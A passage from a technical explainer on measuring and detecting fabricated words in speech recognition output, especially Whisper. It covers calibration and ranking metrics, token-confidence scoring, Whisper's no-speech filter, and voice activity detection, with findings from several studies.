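The reference can also be wrong. Hume AI, a company that builds voice models, gives an example from VoxPopuli, the collection of parliamentary speeches that Waldendorf and colleagues used. The speaker begins with "Thank you", but the reference leaves it out. A recogniser that correctly transcribes those words is scored as making two insertions, which would give a word error rate of 0.4 if the reference had five words.

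A language model can read both texts and judge whether the difference looks like a mishearing, but its labels can be unreliable. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini this way and found that it agreed closely with human judges. The outputs in that check all had word error rates above 60%, where fabrication is relatively easy to recognise. On HALAS, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 62.6% but a precision of only 30.1%, so about seven in ten of the transcripts it flagged contained no fabrication.

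### Why average error rates hide fabrication

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 17 text-reading systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most of the pages are typewritten, and the scans come from degraded microfilm. They measured character error rate (CER), which is like word error rate but counts characters.

Qwen 3.6, a general model that generates text from images, had the lowest median error, at 1.72% in its reasoning mode, but its mean error was 11.17%. DocTR, a traditional system with separate stages for finding and reading text, had a higher median (5.74%) but a lower mean (10.23%), so which system looks better depends on the average used.

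Gardella and colleagues attribute the gap to occasional large failures. Some models skipped whole regions of a page, and others repeated the same characters in a loop. If every ordinary page had an error rate of 1.72%, about 17 pages with a rate of 100% would produce Qwen's mean. These failures have little effect on the median, but they raise the mean enough to indicate a problem.

Invented words barely change the mean or median error rate. Suppose a model adds a 15-character name to a list on a page of 2,000 characters. The error rate for that page rises by 0.75 percentage points, the mean over 175 pages rises by about 0.004 points, and the median probably stays the same. Yet a historian might be searching the page for names.

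Gardella and colleagues found that models added names to clearly legible lists and replaced people and countries with others. Several also produced plausible words for a patch with no readable text, even though the prompt told them to mark unreadable text and not to invent any. The paper gives examples of these errors but no counts, so it shows that a low error rate can coexist with fabrication, but not how much fabrication there was.

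Average word error rates can be just as uninformative for speech. One of the recognisers that Frieske and Shi trained on partly mismatched transcripts had a word error rate of 6.99% on clean audiobook recordings. The recogniser they trained on the original transcripts had a rate of 7.27%, so by this measure the one with corrupted training data looked slightly better.

### Measures of a confidence score

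Once the outputs are labelled, the choice of measure affects which weaknesses are visible. In an invented example, each of 1,000 transcribed words has a confidence score of either 0.9 or 0.7.

| Confidence score | Correct | Misheard | Fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 | 41 | 9 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 350 | 143 | 7 | 500 |

**Expected calibration error** measures how far the scores are from observed accuracy. The words go into bins with similar scores, and the error is

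sum over all bins of (share of words in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average score in the bin|

Here 90% of the words scored 0.9 are right, as are 70% of those scored 0.7, so the calibration error is zero. But the scores do not help distinguish fabricated words from correct ones. The same share of each, 56.25%, scored 0.9 (450 of the 800 correct words and nine of the 16 fabricated ones). Withholding every word scored 0.7 would therefore remove the same proportion of correct words as of fabricated ones.

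**Normalised cross entropy** measures how much better the scores are than giving every word the same average. Each correct word incurs a penalty of −ln(score) and each wrong word a penalty of −ln(1 − score), so a confident mistake costs a lot. The formula is

(average penalty with one constant score − average penalty with the actual scores) / average penalty with one constant score

where the constant is the overall accuracy, 0.8 in this case. The two average penalties are 0.500 and 0.468, which gives 0.065. Perfect scores would give 1 and the constant itself gives 0. The small gain comes from the misheard words, which mostly have the lower score. If the recogniser had used 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, the ranking would be unchanged, but the normalised cross entropy would fall to −0.40 and the calibration error would rise to 0.17.

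**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a detector ranks outputs. It is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. In the example, AUROC is 0.67 for misheard words against correct ones and 0.50, the same as guessing, for fabricated words against correct ones.

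AUROC can also be calculated for measures that need a reference transcript. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) found in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* that the character error rate of a single transcript had an AUROC of 0.82 for fabrication on HALAS. Error rates for individual transcripts therefore contain some information about fabrication, which averaging across transcripts hides. However, an operator can't calculate these error rates without the correct transcripts.

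**Precision-recall area** is the better choice when the operator cares what share of alarms are correct. Loosening a detector's threshold catches more bad outputs (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of the alarms are correct (lower precision). The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the share of bad outputs in the test set, rather than 0.5, so areas from different test sets are hard to compare.

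For example, Waldendorf and colleagues tested perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its output, on Qwen-2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. The area was 0.49 on parliamentary speeches and 0.69 on CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations. They suggest that uncertainty is more informative in noisy conversation, which may be right. But the share of outputs with a fabrication label was also higher on CALLHOME, at 20.6% compared with about 3% on the speeches, and that would have raised the area even if perplexity ranked the outputs no better.

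**Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate** is the share of fabrications a detector catches when the tester sets a single threshold that flags, say, 5% of the good outputs. This is close to the decision an operator has to make, but the measure is unreliable in small tests. With 150 good outputs, a 5% false alarm rate depends on seven or eight recordings.

A **risk-coverage curve** plots selective risk against coverage as the system withholds more output, starting with the least confident. Coverage is the share of output kept, and selective risk is the error rate within it. In the example, keeping every word gives a risk of 20%, and keeping only the words scored 0.9 gives a risk of 10% at 50% coverage. But the share of fabricated words among those kept rises from 1.6% to 1.8%, because the low-scoring words withheld are disproportionately misheard ones.

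Waldendorf and colleagues use a similar curve to calculate a prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the detector rejects outputs in the best possible order and 0 if it rejects them at random. Their detectors for Qwen-2-Audio scored about 0.5 on both the speeches and the telephone conversations. An operator could have kept the same detector for both but would have needed a new threshold. The detectors flagged just under 4% of the outputs on the speeches and between 67% and 79% on the conversations, more than three times the share of conversation outputs that the automatic rule had labelled as fabricated.

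### How the base rate changes precision

A detector's precision depends heavily on how common fabrication is, which is called the base rate:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The Whisper detector in *Residual Stream Contrast* caught 82.2% of fabrications at a 5% false alarm rate on a test set of 325 outputs. The table shows what those two rates would mean for 10,000 segments.

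| Segments fabricated | Fabrications caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
| 23.8% | 1,956 of 2,380 | 381 | 84% |
| 54.7% | 4,496 of 5,470 | 227 | 95% |

Each of the three base rates is plausible in some setting. The lowest is close to what Koenecke and colleagues found in interviews, 23.8% is the HALAS figure for Whisper large-v3, and Zolkepli found a rate above 54.7% on silent clips. The calculation assumes that the detector works equally well in all three settings, which is unlikely, but changing the base rate alone raises precision from 14% to 95%.

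A detector with 14% precision may still be useful to a human reviewer, who could check 577 flagged segments instead of all 10,000 and find 82 of the 100 fabrications. Automatic deletion would be much harder to justify, because it would remove 495 good segments along with those 82. At a base rate of 1%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real.

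### Ordinary errors are a different test

In the 1,000-word example, a detector that caught all 184 misheard words and none of the 16 fabricated ones would have found 92% of the errors, so a test that counts every wrong word as an error would make it look excellent. Such a detector is plausible, because a misheard word often has alternatives that the model scores almost as highly, while a fabricated one, like "bowl" in the bread recording, may have none.

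Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained a simple classifier to predict hallucinations from Whisper large-v3's internal state. It was right 93.4% of the time on audiobook recordings. The examples labelled as hallucinations were the 200 transcripts with the highest word error rates, and the good examples were transcripts with no errors. Many of the worst transcripts may contain recognition errors rather than fabricated text, and the test left out all the transcripts between these two extremes.

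Barański and colleagues refitted the same type of classifier to the human labels in HALAS, which do not count misheard words as fabrications. It detected 49.1% of the fabricated transcripts, and 57.8% of the transcripts it flagged were fabricated. Its accuracy was 87.1%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored about 85%, because the published figures imply that only about 15% of the test transcripts were fabricated. Harder recordings probably explain part of the drop from the audiobook result, but the change of labels matters too.

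A paper's title does not reliably indicate which errors the paper tested. In *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026) call their method an error detection framework and report an average precision, which estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, of 0.64 on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences. An operator worried about invented text would need that figure for fabrications alone. Whisper's built-in confidence values show how much detecting fabrications can differ from detecting errors in general. These values should flag output that is low-confidence, repetitive or produced from audio without speech, but when Jasiński and colleagues trained a classifier on them to find the fabrications in HALAS, its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 23.6%.

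## Turning token probabilities into calibrated word confidence

Token probabilities are a poor detector of fabrication on their own, but starting with them takes the least extra computation because the model has already produced them. To turn them into word confidence, software has to reduce the distribution at each position to a score, combine the scores of the tokens in each word, and map the result to how often words with that combined score have been correct. Oneață, Caranica and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied this procedure to audiobooks, TED talks and sentences read by volunteers.

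### Scoring a token

The simplest score is the probability of the token the generator chose. It ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. If a token has a probability of 0.60, a single rival might have the other 0.40, or four rivals might have 0.10 each. Shannon entropy separates these cases:

H = −(sum over all tokens of p × ln p)

The entropy is 0.67 with one rival token and 1.23 with four. When one token has nearly all the probability, the entropy is close to 0.

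Entropy rises with doubt, so it has to be turned round to serve as confidence. One way is to divide it by its largest possible value, which is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens, and subtract the result from 1. With 1,024 tokens the two cases then score 0.90 and 0.82, which is high for such doubtful tokens and leaves little room for a threshold. Laptev and Ginsburg (2022), in *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation*, preferred

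confidence = (V × e^(−H) − 1) / (V − 1)

which gives 0.51 and 0.29.

They also replaced Shannon entropy with Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable constant α:

H = (1 − sum of p^α) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this measure becomes Shannon entropy. Smaller values of α give unlikely tokens more weight. At α = 1/3, the setting that worked best, a token with a probability of 0.001 contributes 0.1 to the sum. This helps with models that put almost all the probability on one token even when that token is wrong.

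Computing entropy requires the whole probability distribution over tokens. This is easy with an open model, but most commercial services return at most the log probabilities of the chosen tokens. *Beyond WER* (2025) approximates entropy for Whisper from the 50 most probable tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Waldendorf and colleagues use mean entropy as a baseline for language models that accept audio.

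### From tokens to a word

Suppose a recogniser builds one word from three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95.

| Rule | Calculation | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.60 |
| Mean | (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 3 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.7, an operator would keep the word under the mean and withhold it under the other two rules.

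Multiplying token probabilities penalises long words. For example, seven tokens at 0.95 each give a word confidence of only 0.70. Some of this penalty is justified, because one of Laptev and Ginsburg's recognisers misrecognised 1.1% of words made up of one or two tokens, but 5.5% of words with more than six. Taking the mean can make confidence too high, since two high-probability tokens can offset a low-probability one.

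Oneață and colleagues compared the rules using log probabilities, where a sum ranks words the same way as the product of the raw probabilities. The sum and the minimum both beat the average by a small but statistically significant margin. On clean audiobooks, AUROC was 0.82 for both and 0.81 for the average. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) found the same order with Whisper in *Pisets*, a transcription system for Russian lectures and interviews.

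Bondarenko and colleagues also point out that even the product isn't quite the probability of the word. Whisper can write "cat" as one token, as "Cat", or as "C" followed by "at", so the spoken word's probability is divided among these spellings. If "cat" has 0.55 and "Cat" 0.40, the two together give the word a probability of 0.95, but the score for "cat" is only 0.55. None of these rules can score a word that the recogniser left out.

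### Fitting the calibration map

A score of 0.51 does not yet mean that the word has a 51% chance of being right. To find out what it does mean, a developer runs the recogniser on held-out speech (transcribed recordings that it did not train on), aligns the output with the reference and labels each word right or wrong. Oneață and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

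Here s is the word score, and the fit chooses a and b to maximise the probability of the observed labels. For the three-token word, s is the logarithm of the product, or −0.67. If the fit gave a = 1.5 and b = 2, the word's confidence would be 0.73. A word whose tokens all had probability 1 would get 0.88, the highest value this curve allows. That would be appropriate if roughly one in eight of the highest-scoring words were wrong on the held-out speech.

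Temperature scaling makes its correction earlier, on the raw scores that go into softmax:

probability of token i = e^(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of e^(z_j / T)

where z is a token's raw score and T is the temperature, a positive number fitted on held-out speech. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. In the bread recording, the invented "bowl" had a raw score of 6 against 2 and 1 for its rivals, and a probability of 0.98. A temperature of 2 lowers that to 0.82. The order of the tokens at that position stays the same, and software can apply the temperature to the confidence score alone without touching the transcript.

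### Why calibration may not improve detection

AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs. A strictly increasing map, such as the logistic curve with a > 0, preserves that order, so it can correct every output without changing AUROC.

Four of Laptev and Ginsburg's entropy scores are increasing functions of one another. All four had an AUROC of 0.8585 on the same test, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.029 to 0.290.

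Temperature scaling, by contrast, can change which of two tokens has the higher confidence, because it acts on each distribution before the software reduces it to one number. Suppose one token has a raw score of 1 and a single alternative at 0, while another has a raw score of 4 and 15 alternatives at 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.78. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.33, so the order is reversed.

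Temperature scaling can help. On TED talks, it raised the AUROC of Oneață and colleagues' summed entropy score from 0.776 to 0.835, but raised that of the summed log probability only from 0.800 to 0.811. Averaging 64 runs with random parts of the network switched off brought the entropy score's AUROC to 0.855, a further gain of 0.02 that took a lot of computation. These figures cover all wrong words together, so they do not show how well the scores detect invented ones.

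### Words invented from noise

Laptev and Ginsburg tested invented words separately. They played strong noise without speech to two recognisers trained on audiobooks, a CTC model and a transducer, which produced 0.40 and 0.43 words per second respectively. They set each confidence threshold to withhold 5% of the correct words in ordinary speech, then counted how many of the invented words it withheld. The table gives the results for the CTC model.

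| Word score | AUROC for wrong words in speech | Noise words withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Product of maximum probabilities | 0.847 | 36.8% |
| Product of Shannon entropy scores | 0.854 | 40.5% |
| Minimum of Tsallis entropy scores | 0.880 | 37.7% |
| Mean of Tsallis entropy scores | 0.903 | 33.4% |

Filtering by the best score withheld about 40% of the invented words. In a minute of noise, the recogniser would produce about 24 words, and about 14 would still reach the reader. Plain maximum probability did nearly as well, so most of that 40% doesn't come from using entropy.

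The score that best ranked wrong words in real speech performed worst on noise, so an operator who chose a score by its AUROC on transcribed speech would have picked the wrong one for handling noise. On the transducer, the product of Shannon entropy scores withheld only 21%, while the minimum of Tsallis scores withheld 38.6%.

The same scores would probably catch less from a decoder like Whisper's, which, unlike a CTC model, can build on its first invented word.

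### Whisper's overconfidence in noise

A map fitted on clean recordings may fail on noisy ones. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested an English-only version of Whisper on 400 sentences, each mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. Whisper's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated in mild noise, with a calibration error of about 0.04, and remained so until the noise had roughly three times the power of the speech. At the highest noise levels, more than 30 times the power of the speech, the error reached 0.24.

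Confident mistakes caused most of the damage. In heavy noise, 10–20% of all tokens were wrong even though Whisper had given them a probability above 0.7, compared with about 5% in mild noise.

Using one temperature for every token would also lower the confidence of tokens that deserve high confidence. Huo and colleagues therefore trained a small network to flag tokens that looked overconfident and to choose a temperature above 1 for each of them. Its inputs included the token's probability, entropy and identity, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. Only about 30% of the flagged tokens were overconfident, but the network found about 70% of all overconfident tokens.

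Across the noisier half of the range, this cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. Applying a separate temperature for each noise level to every token reduced the error only to 0.082, so most of the improvement seems to have come from choosing which tokens to correct.

The ranking hardly changed, with the equal error rate falling from 28.8% to 27.8%. The method also doubled the calibration error, from 0.038 to 0.076, when the noise was one to three times as powerful as the speech. The results are weak evidence about fabrication, because Huo and colleagues removed obvious hallucinations first. One of their filters was a low average log probability, which Whisper's software also uses to decide when to retry a segment.

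### Using the beam search

Many recognisers choose their output by beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and ranks them by total log probability. The winning transcript may contain a token that was only the second or third choice at its position, because the later words fit it better. A second-choice token can't have a probability above 1/2, and a third-choice token can't have one above 1/3, however clearly the rest of the sentence supports it. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, found that softmax probabilities were systematically too low for such tokens when they were correct, while other probabilities were too high, so a single temperature cannot correct both.

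Their remedy is a network with about 600 parameters. For each token, it takes the score, the rank, the total scores of the text before and after it, and the four highest scores at that position. A word-level version uses similar inputs but omits the four highest scores. The search has already computed all of these inputs, so the network adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per utterance. The table compares the word-level version with ordinary softmax confidence.

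| Test speech | Calibration error, softmax → new score | AUROC, softmax → new score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.67% → 0.35% | 0.931 → 0.899 |
| Volunteers' recordings, network trained on audiobooks | 23.84% → 18.62% | 0.792 → 0.778 |
| Volunteers' recordings, network trained on similar recordings | 23.84% → 2.27% | 0.792 → 0.891 |
| Dinner-party conversation, network trained on similar speech | 10.79% → 3.42% | 0.828 → 0.829 |

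On audiobooks the new score is much better calibrated but separates right words from wrong ones somewhat less well. Unlike the logistic curve, it combines several inputs, so it can improve or worsen the ranking of words. An operator who only wants to find errors in transcripts of clean speech would do better with plain softmax.

On the volunteers' recordings, the score remained badly calibrated when the network was trained on audiobooks. Training on 20,000 utterances of matching speech cut the calibration error by about nine-tenths and also improved the ranking. Jia and Van hamme acknowledge that the method fails under serious mismatch, and that it needs beam search, because a decoder that takes only the top token at each step provides too little information.

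### Scores that find one bad phrase

An operator may want one score for a whole transcript instead of a score for each word, but averaging the word scores can hide a few invented words. If 18 words score 0.98 and two neighbouring words score 0.30, the average is still 0.91. Using the lowest token score avoids this, but a rare name or a word split oddly into tokens can then give a correct transcript a low score.

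Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for the least confident pair of neighbouring words. Their method

1. puts the tokens back together into words
2. averages the token probabilities within each word
3. averages the scores of each pair of adjacent words
4. takes the lowest pair as the confidence of the whole text.

In the 20-word example, the result is 0.30. If only one word had scored 0.30, the lowest pair would have scored 0.64, so a single odd word lowers the result less.

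Qiao and colleagues tested this on written answers from language models, most of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives AUROC for finding bad answers. Perplexity is an average over the whole answer.

| Test | Perplexity | Lowest token | Lowest pair of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions (average of 16 tests) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Factual errors in open-ended answers | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
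| Statements with no support in the supplied text | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The gain on factual questions is substantial, and the method takes little compute. It needs one answer and its token probabilities. Generating 100 answers took 11.2 seconds, compared with 30.7 seconds for the seven answers per question that some rival methods need. A threshold chosen on one set of questions also worked tolerably on others, averaging 69% accuracy when right and wrong answers count equally.

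The last row is the closest to transcription, because the model was given a source and added something the source did not contain. The score is only slightly better than guessing there. It ranked an answer claiming that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War in the riskiest 0.1% of comparable answers. But when a model given passages about boiling eggs added instructions for baking them in an oven, the score ranked that answer among the safest 1%.

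Corpataux and colleagues apply a related idea to Whisper, feeding sudden dips between neighbouring tokens to a classifier.

### Invented text that predicts itself

The baked eggs and the mixing bowl are the same kind of failure. Suppose Whisper gave the invented sentence in the bread recording these probabilities:

In 0.20, a 0.75, large 0.60, mixing 0.85, bowl 0.98, combine 0.80, the 0.95, softened 0.72, butter 0.97

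A threshold of 0.7 would remove "In" and "large" and keep seven words that nobody said. The average is 0.76. The only strong sign of an error is at the start, where the decoder stopped transcribing the recording and began generating a recipe. After that, the earlier words make the later ones probable.

A local score would catch that opening, with a lowest pair of 0.475, but real sentences often begin with low probabilities too. The Vietnamese apology on OpenAI's forum opened with an ordinary word at 0.55%, and a rule strict enough to reject every doubtful opening would reject much correct speech. A local score may also miss stock phrases. "Thank you" is such a common way to begin or end a recording that the generator might assign a high probability to both words.

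A mishearing can also lead to invented text. In an example from *Beyond WER*, the reference begins "Silahlar" ("weapons"), but Whisper outputs "Selamun Aleykum" ("peace be upon you"), which starts with a similar sound and continues as a familiar greeting.

The effect can continue beyond the sentence. Whisper processes long recordings in segments, and the software can supply each segment's text as context for the next. *Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae et al., 2026) reports that this context can amplify hallucinations and repetition loops. A repeated phrase is easy to predict from its earlier copies, so its token probabilities may rise as the loop goes on.

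Neither rescaling nor a better average solves this. *Residual Stream Contrast* points out that confidence alone does not test whether the transcript "needed" the audio. Confidence still has some value, since the paper's detector, which does make that test, beat average log probability by only 0.051 AUROC on 1,663 Whisper outputs. Some fabrications evidently come with low probabilities, perhaps because poor sound makes both the opening and the continuation uncertain.

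### Where token scores are still useful

Token scores work best on real speech, when the likely errors are misheard words and a person will check the doubtful ones. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this on seven Russian lectures of 20 to 40 minutes, transcribed with Whisper large-v3. Marking the least certain 5% of words caught 35% of the wrong ones, seven times as many as marking words at random. An editor checking only the marked words would not find the places where Whisper had left a word out.

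They also tried two signals that need more computation: disagreement with a second recogniser, and disagreement with Whisper's own transcript of the same audio slowed down by a third. Neither consistently beat the token scores. Seven recordings are too few to show which signal is best, but the token scores were at least competitive and needed no extra computation.

Token probabilities are more useful on clear speech, because it leaves little doubt about most words and a low score stands out. Yeo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR*, measured token confidence in a recogniser that fills in its tokens in parallel. On clean audiobooks, 94.8% of tokens had a confidence of at least 0.90, compared with 44.1% when the underlying language model summarised news articles. Confidence was less concentrated at the high end on recordings of meetings, which were unlike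 the recogniser's training speech. In Oneață and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for the product of token probabilities fell from 0.82 on clean audiobooks to 0.65 on volunteers' recordings, where the recogniser's word error rate was 28.6%.

The lecture system filters out silence and noise before transcription instead of relying on token scores to deal with them. One model finds the stretches that seem to contain speech, and another discards those that turn out to be other sounds. Whisper transcribes only what is left, so its token probabilities mostly serve to separate words it recognised well from words it recognised badly.

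## Rejecting audio that contains no speech

Discarding silence and noise is the modern counterpart of utterance rejection. Yao's telephone system used a separate acoustic test for this. Token scores are a weak substitute, since filtering with even the best of Laptev and Ginsburg's scores removed only about 40% of the words that a recogniser produced from noise. Whisper's vocabulary also includes a no-speech token, and the probability that the decoder assigns to it at the start of a segment is used to estimate how likely it is that nobody is speaking.

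### Whisper's built-in filter

Whisper processes a recording in windows of up to 30 seconds and calculates three values for each window. Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the software, lists the default thresholds.

| Value | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No-speech probability | Probability of the no-speech token | 0.6 |
| Average log probability | Confidence in the output tokens | −1 |
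| Compression ratio | Length of the text divided by its length after gzip compression | 2.4 |

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−1, or 0.37. Repeated text compresses well, so a compression ratio above 2.4 suggests a loop. OpenAI's *Create transcription* includes a sample response in which a sentence about a beach has a no-speech probability of 0.01, an average log probability of −0.29 and a compression ratio of 1.24, all on the safe side of their thresholds.

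The software applies the thresholds as follows:

1. It transcribes the window at a temperature of 0, which means always choosing the most probable token.
2. If the average log probability is below −1 or the compression ratio is above 2.4, it tries again at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.0. At these settings it picks tokens at random, and a higher temperature gives improbable tokens a better chance.
3. If the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1, it stops retrying and outputs nothing.

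If all six attempts fail and step 3 does not apply, the software keeps the last one.

Step 3 has two conditions because Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found, while developing Whisper, that the no-speech probability alone was not enough to identify silence (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Adding the silence rule lowered the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. Retrying at higher temperatures changed none of the seven results. These collections consist mostly of speech, so they are a poor test of how either rule affects fabrication.

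An earlier version of the code stopped retrying whenever the no-speech probability was above 0.6. It could therefore keep a repetitive transcript, because the high no-speech probability prevented a retry and a high log probability prevented the transcript from being discarded. The correction shown in SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* treats a window as silent only if the log probability is also too low.

Whisper has another rule, off by default, that uses timing. It flags words that have a probability below 0.15 or last less than 0.133 seconds or more than two seconds. If enough of the words in a phrase are flagged and the phrase has silence on both sides, the software skips it. This restores a little of the way a pipeline recogniser accounts for time, but according to Mintlify, calculating word timings adds 20–30% to the processing time.

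### Why confident fabrications pass

The silence rule removes text only when the token probabilities are low. The invented sentence about softened butter has an average log probability of −0.36, so Whisper would output it even if the no-speech probability were 0.95.

Whisper's thresholds on no-speech probability and log probability usually fail to reject noise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on 26,963 non-speech clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. With large-v3, 86.88% of the clips got past the two thresholds, compared with 72.63% for the much smaller Whisper small. Many fabrications had both a low no-speech probability and a high log probability, so they passed both thresholds. These signals also do badly on recordings of real speech, where Jasiński and colleagues got an F1 score of only 23.6%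 from them.

Many of the fabrications are stock phrases, which may help to explain the high probabilities. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples from users. Silence in Arabic becomes "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", and in German it may become a subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF. These look like subtitles that ran over footage without speech. Aparin and colleagues note that nobody curated Whisper's training data by hand, so the data may pair silence or music with arbitrary text. If that is the cause, the model has learned to associate silence with particular phrases and is not just filling a gap with plausible language.

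Invented text that is not rejected also becomes context for later windows, unless the operator turns this default off. Popular AI (2026), in *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it*, cites a user whose microphone failed during a recording, and Whisper repeated Chinese phrases for that part of the audio. It recommends transcribing such a clip again without the earlier text. If the first invented phrase remains but the repetition disappears, the earlier text was causing the repetition.

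An operator could drop the second condition and reject on the no-speech probability alone. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, by Maryam Abbasihafshejani and Murtuza Jadliwala, tests this rule. With Whisper medium, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the share of non-speech clips that still produced text from 29.5% to 20.4%. Lowering it to 0.4 cut the share to 13.1%, while wrong rejections of audiobook clips rose from 0.14% to only 0.80%. With large-v3, lowering the threshold to 0.5 cut the share only from 47.2% to 46.0%. Changing the threshold is therefore worth trying, but the effect depends heavily on the model.

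### Software that leaves the filter out

The thresholds are part of the software that runs the network, so other software may not have them. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models on servers, has no setting for any of the three thresholds or for the use of earlier text. But the sample response in vLLM's documentation includes the average log probability and the compression ratio, so an operator could rebuild part of the filter. Cloudflare's hosted version of Whisper offers all three thresholds at the usual values.

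In other software, the setting may exist but have no effect. A forum post by rizwanishaq, *Audio input consists of only 3000. Short-form transcription is activated*, quotes a warning from Hugging Face's software that the no-speech threshold "will be ignored" for a short clip. OpenAI's own service returns all three values for whisper-1, but its examples for the newer gpt-4o-transcribe return only token log probabilities.

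### How often Whisper writes text for non-speech audio

Zolkepli reports that in a September 2026 benchmark, Whisper large-v3 produced words on 61.9% of 42 room-tone clips, and some output on all of them if a lone full stop counts. The clips were artificial, with six noise levels and seven durations. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same model produced text on only 40.3% of clips.

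The two papers used different audio. Barański and colleagues tested everyday sounds from four public collections, after removing all music and anything that might contain a voice. Leaving out music explains little of the gap in their results, because Zolkepli's overall rate for words on non-speech audio would fall only from about 92% to 89% without the music clips.

The two tests also decoded the audio differently. Both used a temperature of 0 without retries, but Barański and colleagues set the language to English and kept Whisper's other defaults, so the silence rule was probably on. In Zolkepli's test, every clip produced output, so the rule was either off or removed nothing.

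Barański and colleagues applied a text clean-up that strips punctuation, so a lone full stop would have counted as empty. Their 40.3% is therefore comparable with Zolkepli's rates for words, not with the 100%.

Nobody has run both procedures on the same clips, but three papers tested large-v3 on sounds from the FSD50K collection after removing clips with voices.

| Source | A clip counts if | Share of clips |
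|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | there is any output | 100% |
| Zolkepli | the output contains words | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | it passes Whisper's two-condition silence rule | 73.6% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | text remains after rejection on no-speech probability alone | 21.35% |

The clips are not identical, and the last figure also appears for Whisper small, so one of the two may be a copying error. Still, the figures are in the order one would expect from increasingly strict filters. A fabrication rate for non-speech audio means little unless the reader knows which filter was used.

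The choice of recordings matters at least as much. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and kept those where it produced words although a voice detector found no speech, or where it repeated a token at least six times in a row. These made up 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, which come from YouTube and often have heavy background noise, but only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which also includes YouTube audio, along with podcasts. GigaSpeech contains only the parts of its recordings with speech, which excludes most of the places where Whisper fabricates text. A developer who tests only on such data could easily conclude that the problem is negligible.

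### Voice activity detectors and phrase lists

The GigaSpeech result suggests cutting the audio down to speech before transcribing it. A voice activity detector is a separate, usually small model that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. *WhisperX* (Bain, Huh and colleagues, 2023) runs one before Whisper. It drops the non-speech parts, then joins the rest into chunks of about 30 seconds, with boundaries at points where there is little speech.

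Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared this with other remedies for large-v3. The fabrication rates in the table are averages over three collections of non-speech sounds, and the speech comes from clean audiobook recordings.

| Remedy | Non-speech clips with text | Speech clips rejected | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-speech probability alone, threshold 0.6 | 47.2% | 0.04% | 4.06% |
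| List of invented phrases | 44.1% | not reported | not reported |
| WhisperX | 5.2% | 0% | 2.67% |
| Projection, applied selectively | 4.1% | 2.86% | 6.17% |
| Projection, always on | 0.85% | 10.50% | 12.95% |

WhisperX removed about 90% of the fabrications and rejected no speech, so it seems a good place to start. Audiobooks are an easy case for a voice detector, though. Whispered or distant speech is much harder to distinguish from noise, and Whisper cannot recover a passage that the detector has dropped. A detector may also let through noises that resemble speech.

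Phrase lists delete known hallucinations from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues (2025) published a list of 294 common ones, which they called a Bag of Hallucinations. The list in the table came from a small set of development clips, and it failed mainly because it lacked most of the hallucinations produced on the test clips.

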